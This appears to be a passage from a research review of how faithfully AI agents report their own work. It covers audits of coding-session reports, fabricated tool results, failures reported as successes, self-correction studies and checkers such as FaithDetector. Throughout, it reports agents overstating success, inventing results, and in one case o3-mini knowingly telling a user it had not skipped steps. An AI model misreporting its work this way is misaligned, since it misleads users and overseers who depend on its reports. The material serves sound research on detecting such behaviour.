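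Gurram's rule for fabricated tool use shows a limit of exact matching. It flags a run if no tool returned anything but the answer reports a tool's result. On 734 runs without a tool call, a GPT-4.1-mini judge agreed with 96.4% of the rule's alarms, but the rule caught only 66.3% of the cases that the judge flagged. There were no human labels, so these figures measure agreement with the judge, not accuracy. Because none of these runs contained a tool call, errors in matching calls can't explain the missed cases. The rule missed them because it failed to detect that the answer's wording claimed a tool's result.

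## Audits of what real agents report about their work

Tests with planted errors measure what a checker can catch, but not how often agents make false claims in real work. In 2025, the research lab Transluce examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. One such claim appeared in 71 transcripts.

A checker can refute that claim without a log, because the model couldn't have run anything. The released o3 is harder to check. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, it can use Python, web browsing and other tools while it reasons. "I ran the code" may be true, so a checker has to look for the run in the log.

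### Fabricated runs and misnamed methods

Ran and colleagues tested models on AtmosCoder-Bench, their set of textbook atmospheric-science problems that models solve by writing code. Only smaller models fabricated code runs, and they did so rarely. Benchmarks that grade only final answers can hide such cases. In the published records of AtmosSci-Bench, another set of atmospheric-science problems, the researchers found solutions describing code runs that apparently never took place. That benchmark had graded them as ordinary calculation failures.

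A model can also name one method and use another. In a published example from a third benchmark, GPT-4o had to find the order of accuracy of a numerical scheme, meaning how fast its error shrinks as the grid gets finer. It claimed to have done a Taylor expansion and collected the error terms, but it had reached its answer by heuristic judgement. Ran and colleagues found similar mismatches in their own benchmark, where models claimed to use the right concept or parameter but used a different one. If the model's code runs cleanly, the log contains no error, so a checker has to compare the code with the model's description of it.

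Agents with tool access can also invent results when a tool returns nothing. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce, 2026) describes a coding agent whose workflow required it to interview the user and record the answers. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen calls came back empty. After each call, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had made a particular choice. It saved these "decisions" to a file for other agents to follow and summarized them for the user, who asked where the answers had come from. A checker that only looks for missing calls would have passed this report, because the log contains all sixteen.

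### False claims in a random sample of reports

Yang and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit of ordinary work. They used sessions from *SWE-chat*, a collection of 6,000 coding sessions by open-source developers. The collection contains more than 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 tool calls per session.

Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one work report from each where they could. After removing reports that were out of scope or impossible to classify, they had 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the labels. They found at least one contradicted or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Sampling error alone is about ±4.5 percentage points.

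False claims were concentrated in a minority of reports. The published detection scores imply that about 484 of the 2,356 scored claims, or 21%, were unfaithful. Roughly 70% of these were in 57 reports that had three or more each. If unfaithful claims were spread at random, a report with six claims would contain at least one about 75% of the time, twice the observed share. Those 57 reports may have been longer, or one misunderstanding may have produced several false claims. Either way, a reader who finds one false claim in a report has good reason to check the rest.

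The 37% figure is probably too low for these sessions, because the researchers kept reports in the total even when they couldn't check some of the claims against the records, and they may have missed other claims altogether. The figure is also a rate per report, so a session with several reports has more chances to contain a false one. It may not apply to other sessions, since these developers worked in public repositories and chose to share their logs.

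### What the false claims were about

Yang and colleagues used a separate collection to classify false claims. They started with 1,221 complaints about inaccurate reports and kept the cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the error or corrected it. This left 395 claims, of which they could classify 339. Two researchers coded these independently, with an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.757.

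| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent raised a default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and promised that a new search would show every serious finding, but the interface still requested 100 |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent listed a chart button among seven places it had given a tooltip, but the button still had none |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed silent playback on one audio function, though no test had isolated that function as the cause |
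| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent said its fix was already in a pull request (a proposed set of changes), but the request had merged over an hour before the fix existed |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

Only 11 of the 339 claims misreported a quantity, the kind of error a script that compares numbers is designed to catch. Another 13 were about whether or when an action happened, or what it changed, and signed tool receipts could expose some of those. Checking most of the rest requires judging what the evidence establishes.

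One agent, for instance, merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had done all of this, but it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The pull request didn't contain the change when the agent reported success. The agent pushed the change to the right place only after the user questioned the report. Claims like this one, where some required part was missing, were the largest group of overstated successes, with 110 in total.

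In another 71 claims, the work failed under a condition that the agent had promised to cover. One agent had to give every table in a set of database tables the same indexes. After two tests passed, it announced that all tasks were complete, but its code stopped before adding the indexes to tables that already had a certain kind of key. No command output contradicted the announcement, so a checker could find the fault only by reading the code. A trace that holds only commands and their results therefore isn't enough to check this kind of claim.

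These proportions may not hold for false claims in general. The collection contains only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted, and a feature that doesn't work is much easier to notice than a wrong explanation. Yang and colleagues don't break down their random sample by category.

In the cases with admitted errors, 40.28% of user messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. The broken software probably accounts for some of that difference, since it would annoy users even if the agent had described it honestly.

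### How FaithDetector checks a report

FaithDetector, the checker that Yang and colleagues built from these categories, works in three steps:

1. It reads the complete report and the log up to that point, and picks out the checkable claims.
2. It compares each claim with the log. The categories tell it what to ask: what an observation really showed, whether the evidence belongs to the named object or version, how much of the task the work covers, and what supports an explanation.
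3. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the relevant excerpt, the evidence and a reason.

In the baseline, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, received the same report and log and was asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 of 484 | 289 of 484 |
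| False alarms on faithful claims | 42 of 1,872 | 78 of 1,872 |
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |

FaithDetector's more detailed procedure missed 63 unfaithful claims, about a third as many as the plain request, which missed 195. It also nearly halved the false alarms. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference, while the plain request found nothing clearly wrong.

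The comparison doesn't show that the categories caused the improvement. FaithDetector also has to give a verdict on every claim it identifies, while the baseline could answer in any form and stop at any point. Asking the baseline to go through the report claim by claim, without the categories, would separate the effect of the categories from the effect of checking each claim.

Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector. If both accept the same false claim, the evaluation counts the detector as correct. The evaluation leaves out unresolved claims, which are probably among the hardest, and can't count a claim as missed if nobody extracted it for annotation. All the reports come from SWE-chat, where about a fifth of the scored claims were unfaithful. If only 2% were unfaithful elsewhere, and the detector's accuracy stayed the same on faithful claims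 and on unfaithful ones, its precision would fall to about 44%.

### Why other audits find lower rates

Two other audits cover many of the same sessions and report much lower numbers. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the source of the complaints that Yang's group started from, draws on 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. Tang's group had GPT-5.4 search each session for problems that a developer had objected to, then check whether the conversation supported each one. This left 16,118 problems, of which 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work, or about 3,640 cases and about 18 per 100 sessions.

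Transluce counted only severe cases of "overselling", in which an agent gives users a materially better picture of its work than the evidence supports. To count as severe, a case needed serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or flagrant conduct, such as reading a failed test and reporting success. Claude Opus 5 judged 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's internal use, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict before deciding whether it should stand. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

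| Audit | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one contradicted or unsupported claim | 37% of reports |
| Tang and colleagues | False reports that a developer objected to | About 18 per 100 sessions |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | 1.8% of sessions |

These results are compatible because the audits use different standards. One agent had added a link to a website's sidebar and listed it under "Verified working", although it couldn't log in to see the page. By Transluce's rules this is overselling, but borderline rather than severe, because the agent had written and deployed the link successfully and the user could check the sidebar at a glance. Tang and colleagues would not have counted the case if the user had found the link there and said nothing.

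A more serious weakness of counting complaints is that users don't complain about false reports they believe, so the method misses the cases in which a report misled someone. Transluce's figure is probably also too low, because its judge had to resolve any doubt about severity in the agent's favour. The researchers also found it hard to catch agents that misled by omission, since that required checking the whole session.

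It is unclear whether false reports are becoming more common. Tang and colleagues found that false reports made up a growing share of all problems between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of problems per user turn fell, so the number of false reports per turn may have fallen too. The rise in share was not statistically significant in either code-editor sessions or terminal sessions alone. Terminal sessions had a higher share of false reports and became more common over the period, which may explain part of the overall rise.

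Much less evidence exists for work other than software. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes four Claude agents in the AI Village, a project in which agents pursue open-ended goals. Over two weeks, the agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained factual errors or fabrications, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

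### Failed tasks that agents report as successes

In benchmarks, a program can test whether the agent completed the task. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 runs of eight models on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In a typical false success, an airline agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

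The models failed 1,730 runs. In 616 of those (36%), or about 6% of all runs, the agent's closing message claimed success. In 753, the agent reported the failure or handed over to a person, and the rest were ambiguous. The share of failed runs reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to infer in its reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

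Advani sorted the messages by searching for phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot", and a manual check of 200 messages agreed with 91.5% of the labels. But this method combines the closing message with a grade for the whole task, so an agent that truthfully reports issuing a refund but gets another part of the task wrong could still count as a false success. The grade can also miss false claims, because an agent may complete the task and misdescribe how it did so.

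False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check the result, but telecom was the only domain with such a check, and its tasks differ from the others in many other ways.

Advani also tested whether language models could tell false successes from real ones. The best of five judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached an AUC of 64%, where guessing gives 50%. Simple classifiers trained on the words in the transcripts reached about 83% on tasks they hadn't seen. Hiding the closing message raised the Sonnet judge's score from 58% to 64%, so a confident ending seems to mislead judges.

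Two of the other comparisons are less convincing. In one, reviewers can look at only 10% of runs, and the classifier supposedly finds 72% of false successes while the judge finds 13%. But the published precision figures show that these results come from different test sets. False successes made up about 7% of runs in the classifier's set and nearly half in the judge's, so even a perfect judge could find little more than a fifth of them by flagging 10% of its set.

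The other comparison uses AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in apps for shopping, music and payments. Every run in this test had failed, and the task was to separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure. The classifier scored 95% and the best judge 54%. But the judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored about 50%, so the result doesn't measure how well judges detect failure.

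The classifiers learn which words and sequences of calls tend to accompany false success, but they don't check claims against the log either. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, their average AUC fell to between 66% and 70%. They may help reviewers decide which runs to review first, but a reviewer still has to check the claims.

Advani's judge models are also older than GPT-6 Astra, which FaithDetector uses, and they gave one verdict per run instead of checking each claim. The low AUC is therefore weak evidence against using current models to check claims.

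A failed test doesn't always make an agent's report false. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a series of small web-programming tasks and graded their work with hidden tests. He recorded an "over-claim" whenever an agent reported that it had finished but fewer than half of these tests passed. This happened in 11 of 504 steps, all from Codex CLI, OpenAI's terminal agent, running gpt-6.1-sol.

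In those steps, the agent had a one-page file of coding rules. One rule required a unique key on any request that might be sent twice, so that a repeated payment wouldn't go through twice. The agent applied the rule to requests that the task hadn't mentioned, and the hidden tests sent no key. The agent's own tests passed, as it had reported, and it stated in its first message in each project that the key was now required. The log therefore supports its claim about the tests. Whether the work was complete depends on how one reads the instructions, and Dhuri calls the agent's reading defensible.

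### Whether longer sessions contain more false claims

None of these audits breaks down false claims by session length. This is a serious gap because the evidence that errors increase along a chain comes almost entirely from controlled tasks, many of them without tools.

Data from Tang and colleagues allow a rough comparison of false reports in longer and shorter sessions. Terminal sessions had a median of five user turns, and sessions in code editors had three. The published shares imply about 18 complaints about false reports per 100 terminal sessions and 17 per 100 editor sessions, so the longer sessions had hardly more. But the two settings involve different agents and tasks, and people who delegate more work may notice fewer errors. Problems in long sessions were also harder to find because the researchers, to save space, cut each agent turn to 5,000 characters in short sessions and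 to as few as 500 in very long ones.

Advani's AppWorld results don't show a consistent pattern either. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made fewer calls than agents that admitted failure, averaging 23 compared with 37. On the hardest tasks they had made more, averaging 51 compared with 34. The share of failures that agents reported as successes fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest. However, agents usually fail more often on hard tasks, so the number of false successes per task could still rise.

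Dhuri's results show how an early decision can affect later steps. The 11 over-claims came from only four three-step projects. In each project, the agent added the extra requirement in the first step, and it carried over into the later steps. Counting the over-claims as 11 separate errors would exaggerate how often the agent went wrong, just as counting every wrong value after line 3 of the five-line program would.

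A proper test would have to measure the share of claims that are false at different points in a session. Counting sessions with at least one false claim would be misleading, because longer sessions usually contain more reports. If every report had an independent 37% chance of containing a false claim, 37% of sessions with one report would contain a false claim, compared with 90% of sessions with five, even though the agent was equally accurate in both. The test would also have to compare tasks of similar difficulty and separate new errors from inherited ones.

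## Whether a model can catch its own errors

In the audits, a user, a test or a separate checker exposed the false claims. Much of that checking would be unnecessary if agents caught their own false claims before reporting them. How often models do this depends on whether they are still in the conversation where they made the error, are starting a new one, or can run code.

### In the same context

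In the arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps, a response could contain several marked answers. Panda and colleagues therefore calculated accuracy twice, once using only the first marked answer and once counting a response as correct if any marked answer was right. The second figure was only 0.03 percentage points higher on average, or about one response in 3,000. Models almost never replaced a wrong answer with the right one after giving it, even though Qwen3-4B, for example, kept writing long after its first answer. The comparison does not count mistakes that a model fixed in its reasoning before it answered.

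They may have been unable to do better, or they may not have tried. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the error was in the model's own unfinished response, and the model continued from there. In the other, it was in the user's message. A model that had "written" that 1 + 1 is 3 simply ended its turn, but it corrected the same statement when it came from the user. Tsui measured the difference as

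$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's response}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}} .$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a drop from 80% to 28% is a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without thinking, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The table shows how often some of these models reached the right answer after an error in their own response.

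| Model | No addition | After "Wait" | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The typical example in ordinary training sets contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "However", while in two of the sets written by thinking models it contains 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples from one of these sets reduced its blind spot by 76%.

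Every item in the benchmark contained an error, however, so "Wait" was always an appropriate prompt. A model that reconsidered everything would score well on this benchmark but might also abandon correct answers. The results show that models can often redo a problem when prompted, but not that they can tell a wrong step from a right one.

Thinking models did better, with little or no blind spot, but those in the *Contextual Drag* experiments still lost accuracy after seeing failed drafts. A model can also recover without noticing its error, so *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors in agents, records recovery and recognition separately. In its example, an agent keeps switching between two product pages after establishing which product meets the requirements. It may eventually move on and finish the task without recognising the loop. Only recognition helps with trace checking, because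 a model that recovers without noticing its error leaves the earlier false claim in the text.

Training in reasoning also makes a model's stated confidence more informative, at least on problems it can work out. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) asked models how sure they were of each answer. On competition maths, DeepSeek-V3's confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 80%, and DeepSeek-R1's with 94%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUCs were 70% and 71%. DeepSeek-R1 also declined to answer 81 questions on two factual tests, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3. For an agent, checking what it did an hour ago is more like looking up a fact than solving a problem, so better reasoning may not help much.

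### In a fresh context

The classic evidence that models can recognise their own errors comes from 2023. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) asked three models 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before working out the answer. When that first word was wrong, they produced a false justification for it. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745. When asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9,677, it correctly answered no.

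In new sessions, GPT-3.5 recognised 67% of its false justifications, GPT-4 87% and LLaMA-2-70B-chat 94%. A rerun in March 2024 supported the same conclusions. But the researchers had already picked out each false claim and turned it into a narrow question whose correct answer was always "No", so a model that answered "No" to everything would have scored 100%. The high rates therefore show that the models often had the relevant knowledge, but not that they could have found the false claim in a page of their own text.

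Tsui later ran a harder test, using errors that models had made on their own in maths and factual questions. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui's benchmark counts a correction only if the model reaches the right answer, and a model that got a question wrong once may not know the answer. The justifications in the 2023 study were much easier to check, often with a single division. Today's thinking models also reason before they commit to an answer, which avoids the main trigger of the errors in that study. A fresh copy of the model still faces whatever made the original task hard. If it can't run the program, it has to simulate the same lines, and two small models did no better than chance at this even when given a correct program.

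A fresh context removes one source of error, leniency. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for software bugs and then rate from 0 to 10 how likely the fixes were to be correct. Tests determined which fixes worked.

| When the model rated the fix | AUC |
|---|---|
| In a fresh context | 99% |
| In reply to a follow-up question | 92% |
| In the same response that contained the fix | 89% |

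Most of the loss came from models giving higher ratings to fixes that didn't work. In another experiment, leniency made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a hidden malicious instruction. Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the code barely changed its rating. The bias appeared mainly when the model had actually written the code and the conversation already included it as the model's own turn. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason for longer didn't consistently reduce the bias.

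Khullar and colleagues also found that models are much less lenient towards another model's code than towards their own. A developer who tests a self-checker on ready-made examples from another model will therefore overestimate how well it works in use. The experiments used short exchanges, so the size of the bias in an agent session with hundreds of tool calls is unknown.

Removing this bias doesn't guarantee a better review. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6.

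| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second review in the same session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude, new session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |

The differences between the first, third and fourth rows could be chance. The new session significantly outperformed only the second review in the old session. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which uses the same Claude reviews, concludes that a second review helps only in a fresh session.

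This is weak evidence about leniency. Claude had planted the errors in separate sessions, so the reviewer in the original session wasn't judging mistakes it had made there. The automatic scoring compared each finding with a description in Korean, while 20 of the 30 new-session reviews in the first run were in English, which may have lowered their scores. The scoring also counted real defects as false alarms if nobody had planted them.

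### With feedback from running code

Running code can provide information that the model didn't have when it made the error. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, built this into a loop for school maths problems:

1. The model writes a program, and an interpreter runs it.
2. The model receives the result or the error message and writes a critique of its program.
3. It writes a corrected program, and the interpreter runs that.
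4. The loop ends when the result stays the same for two corrections in a row, or after four corrections.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. In the last column, the researchers used the answer key to apply the loop only to programs that had given a wrong answer.

| Model | First program | Loop without the interpreter's feedback | Full loop | Wrong programs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
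| text-davinci-003 | 70.1% | 68.3% | 72.2% | 77.4% |

For ChatGPT, most of the gain came from reconsidering the program, and the interpreter's feedback added only 1.2 points. The older text-davinci-003 got worse without the feedback and slightly better with it. An interpreter's output is limited feedback on such problems because it rarely reveals a wrong formula.

When ChatGPT knew from an answer key which of its programs were wrong, its gain doubled from 5.7 points to 11.4. Without the key, it must have left some wrong programs alone, spoiled some right ones, or both. This fits an older finding by Tyen and colleagues, cited by Tsui, that self-correction fails largely because models are poor at locating errors. Later results suggest the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the responsible step in 41% of AgentHallu's hallucinated runs, while the models in the repair trial by Abdollahi and colleagues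 fixed 58% of their failures when the error was already located. The tasks differed, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Repair also often fails. Even with the answer key, ChatGPT fixed only about two in five of its wrong programs.

Code provides better feedback when it tests the answer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) use a method called code-based self-verification in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*. GPT-4 solves a problem and writes more code to check the result, for example by putting a solution back into the equation. It gives its answer if the check succeeds or if it can't find a suitable check. If the check fails, it solves the problem again and repeats the check.

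GPT-4 with code scored 69.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a final check. Asking it to check its answers in words lowered the score by 0.4 points, while asking it to check by running code raised the score by 3.9 points. About 96% of the answers that a check confirmed were right. Checking with code added only 0.6 points in geometry, where Bai and colleagues also found little benefit from code. Current thinking models are much better at checking in words than GPT-4 was in 2023, so the gap between the two methods may have narrowed.

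### A separate checker

Some recent evidence on agents favours a separate reviewer. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares ways of adding checks to the software around an agent. On one benchmark, the best design with a separate reviewer raised accuracy by 9.5 points, while the best design from the group that includes self-checking raised it by 6.0 points and cost more. On a second benchmark, the gains were 6.6 and 6.2 points, and the separate reviewer again cost less. Having the agent recheck its work at the end helped little for its cost.

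In the same experiments, reviewers didn't consistently do better with the agent's full record than with just the task and the agent's changes, and reading the record raised the reviewer's cost by 29% to 43% on two benchmarks. That is a good reason to leave out the record when the aim is better code. But a reviewer needs the record to check a claim such as "I ran the tests", because the changes alone can't show whether the tests ran.

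It is less clear whether the reviewer should be a different model. In Song's experiment, one new-session review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two new-session reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from using a different model. Different models also share many weaknesses. Song cites an analysis of over 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

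A reviewer can also catch many errors by objecting to everything. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a test in which ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Each wrong piece was paired with a correct one by the same author for the same request. Seven lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three strict reviewers, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The models accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 4% to 19% of pairs. Every reviewer's rejection rate was at most 15 percentage points higher for wrong code than for correct code.

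GPT-6 Astra, one of the strict reviewers, is also the model inside FaithDetector, which caught 87% of unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged only about 2% of faithful ones. So a model that judges code poorly can still be good at checking whether a log supports a sentence. FaithDetector compares one claim at a time with a log, whereas the code reviewers had to decide whether a whole change was right, and the paper limits its conclusion to the information they received. The reviewers' results also show that the near-perfect AUC Khullar and colleagues found for ratings in a fresh context doesn't hold for every kind of code.

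### Not looking, not reading and not reporting

An agent with access to its own log can still fail to use it, and the remedy depends on where the failure occurs. In Advani's customer-service runs, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often inferred that an action had worked without checking. The simplest remedy is to have the software query the database before the agent is allowed to claim success.

Other agents receive evidence of their errors and don't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, although two of its observations had shown what was wrong.

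In 68 of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed.

| What the agents did with the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| Received it but never mentioned it | 41 |
| Acknowledged it and continued unchanged | 19 |
| Acted on it | 7 |

The table can't show how often agents catch their errors, because all 95 runs had failed and the sample leaves out runs in which agents used such evidence to recover. Claude did the annotation, and the researchers didn't measure its agreement with human annotators. When a model doesn't mention the evidence, it is also impossible to tell whether the model overlooked it or gave it too little weight.

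An independent judge is the obvious remedy when an agent never mentions a piece of evidence. The annotator thought a judge could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, but nobody reran the tasks with one to test this. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged something wrong, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that still relied on the false belief.

In the 19 runs where an agent acknowledged the evidence, it failed at a later step. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In a more striking case from Halstead and Westover's factoring test, the summary of o3-mini's reasoning showed the model recognising that it had skipped steps, then deciding to tell the user that it had not because it was confident in its answer. Halstead and Westover chose this example because it was so blatant.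 Removing a code comment which implied that the number was prime made such false assurances much less common, although the model still gave the same wrong answer in almost every run.

o3-mini had already recognised the problem, so more evidence wouldn't have helped. A reader couldn't tell from its final message alone whether it had failed to notice the skipped steps or had noticed and misreported them. Halstead and Westover suspect that training caused the misreporting, because the system that scored the model's answers had no access to its reasoning and so couldn't penalise a false description of it. Their tests were small and informal, and other explanations also fit the results.

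### What an admission after a challenge shows

Agents often admit a false claim as soon as a user questions it, but this doesn't show that they could have caught it themselves, because the question gives them new information. In the case of the miscounted to-do files, the user singled out one number from everything the agent had reported and implied that it was wrong. Checking one suspicious number is far easier than finding it unprompted.

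A model's admission of error may also have little to do with the evidence. Sharma and colleagues found in a 2024 study, which Song cites, that models tend to adjust their answers to what users seem to prefer. A model that yields when challenged will also admit error on correct claims. Suppose a model, when challenged, admits error on 90% of its false claims and 60% of its true ones. If a user challenged every claim in a set where 21% are false, roughly the share in Yang and colleagues' random sample, only 29% of the admissions would be justified.

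Yang and colleagues' collection of admitted errors can't show whether real agents behave like this. It leaves out agents that defended a false claim and agents that wrongly gave up a true one, so it can't be used to measure how well agents detect their own errors.

A fair test would challenge true and false claims in the same words, then compare how often the agent withdraws each kind to measure how well it can tell them apart. Some agents should get only a neutral request to check the whole report, because an agent working alone has nobody to point out the suspicious line. The test should also record whether the agent consulted the log before it answered, since an agent that withdraws a claim without looking hasn't detected an error, even if the claim was false.

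## When the execution record is wrong or incomplete

Checking a claim against a trace works only if the trace is accurate and complete. An event passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the model's context or the log, and any of them can lose or change information.

| Layer | What it passes on | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Program or command | Output and exit code | A test command finds no tests, but the exit code is zero |
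| Tool | A result | A service returns a wrong value in the right format |
| Formatter | The text that the model reads | "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 match |
| Agent software | The model's context | A summary replaces the history and gets it wrong |
| Log | The record for later checks | The log leaves out calls that the model made |

A checker that reads the same text as the agent can catch mistakes the agent made in using that text, but not mistakes in the text itself.

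### Failures that look like successes

The exit code can mislead even when every program works as designed. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied a project whose instructions told agents to run the tests in a folder that no longer existed, so the test program, pytest, ran no tests. The shell still reported success because the agents had sent pytest's output through `tail`, a command that keeps only the last few lines, and `tail` ran without error. Shells such as bash report the exit status of the last command in such a chain, as Atlassian's *Pipelines builds succeeds even on command failure* explains.

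In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its bug fix ran no tests. The output showed this, and the agents generally recovered, which took about two extra tool calls per run. A checker that read only the exit code would have accepted the claim that the tests had passed.

A shell option called `pipefail` makes the whole chain fail if any command in it fails. It also causes false alarms, because some commands return a non-zero code in normal use. The search command `grep`, for example, returns 1 when it finds no match.

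Wrong values are harder to notice than error messages. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) planted single faults in the tools of six models and analysed 1,694 trials. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so in some of the 58.8% they had probably not noticed the wrong value. Asking agents to check each result didn't improve detection.

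Models can also adopt false results from code execution. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted the results of three tools, including a code executor. For each tool, the 14 models tested adopted the false results more than a third of the time on average. Some did so even after questioning the result or stating the correct answer in their reasoning.

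The software that runs the tools can catch some of these errors with rules that every correct result must satisfy. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) gives the example of a filtered list, in which every record must match the filter. That rule catches records that don't belong in the list, but not records that are missing from it.

### Misleading tool formatters

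A tool can also work correctly and still mislead the model, because a formatter turns the tool's internal result into the text that the model reads. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) examines this problem in a research assistant for an archive of 17,807 historical documents. When the assistant searched for documents from 1920, the tool fetched at most 20 of the 4,772 matches. Its output began "Found 20 document(s)" and didn't indicate anywhere that there were more.

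Jeffries built 40 test cases from four kinds of formatter defect, used eight to refine the grading instructions, and kept 32 for the main results. Each case presented one real tool result in two wordings, a defective one and a corrected one that supplied the missing information. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the 32 cases five times in each wording, for 960 answers in total. An answer counted as an overclaim if it made a claim that the database contradicted or the evidence couldn't support. Two models graded the answers, and a person settled their disagreements.

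| Defect in the tool's text | Overclaims, defective wording | Overclaims, corrected wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to have searched the full text, but stopped after a million characters | 120 of 120 (100%) | 9 of 120 (8%) |
| Gives the number of documents fetched, without the total | 74 of 120 (62%) | 0 of 120 (0%) |
| Presents an estimated page number as exact | 120 of 120 (100%) | 24 of 120 (20%) |
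| Doesn't say whether a number identifies a document or a scan | 120 of 120 (100%) | 113 of 120 (94%) |

The rate in the second row is lower because many answers said only that the search had found 20 documents, which was true. In the last row, the user asked for a scan number that the output didn't contain. Even with the corrected wording, only seven of 120 answers said the number was missing, and most gave the document number instead. Almost every document number was also a valid scan number for some unrelated item, so using the wrong one wouldn't produce an error. Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce this distinction because labels aren't enough.

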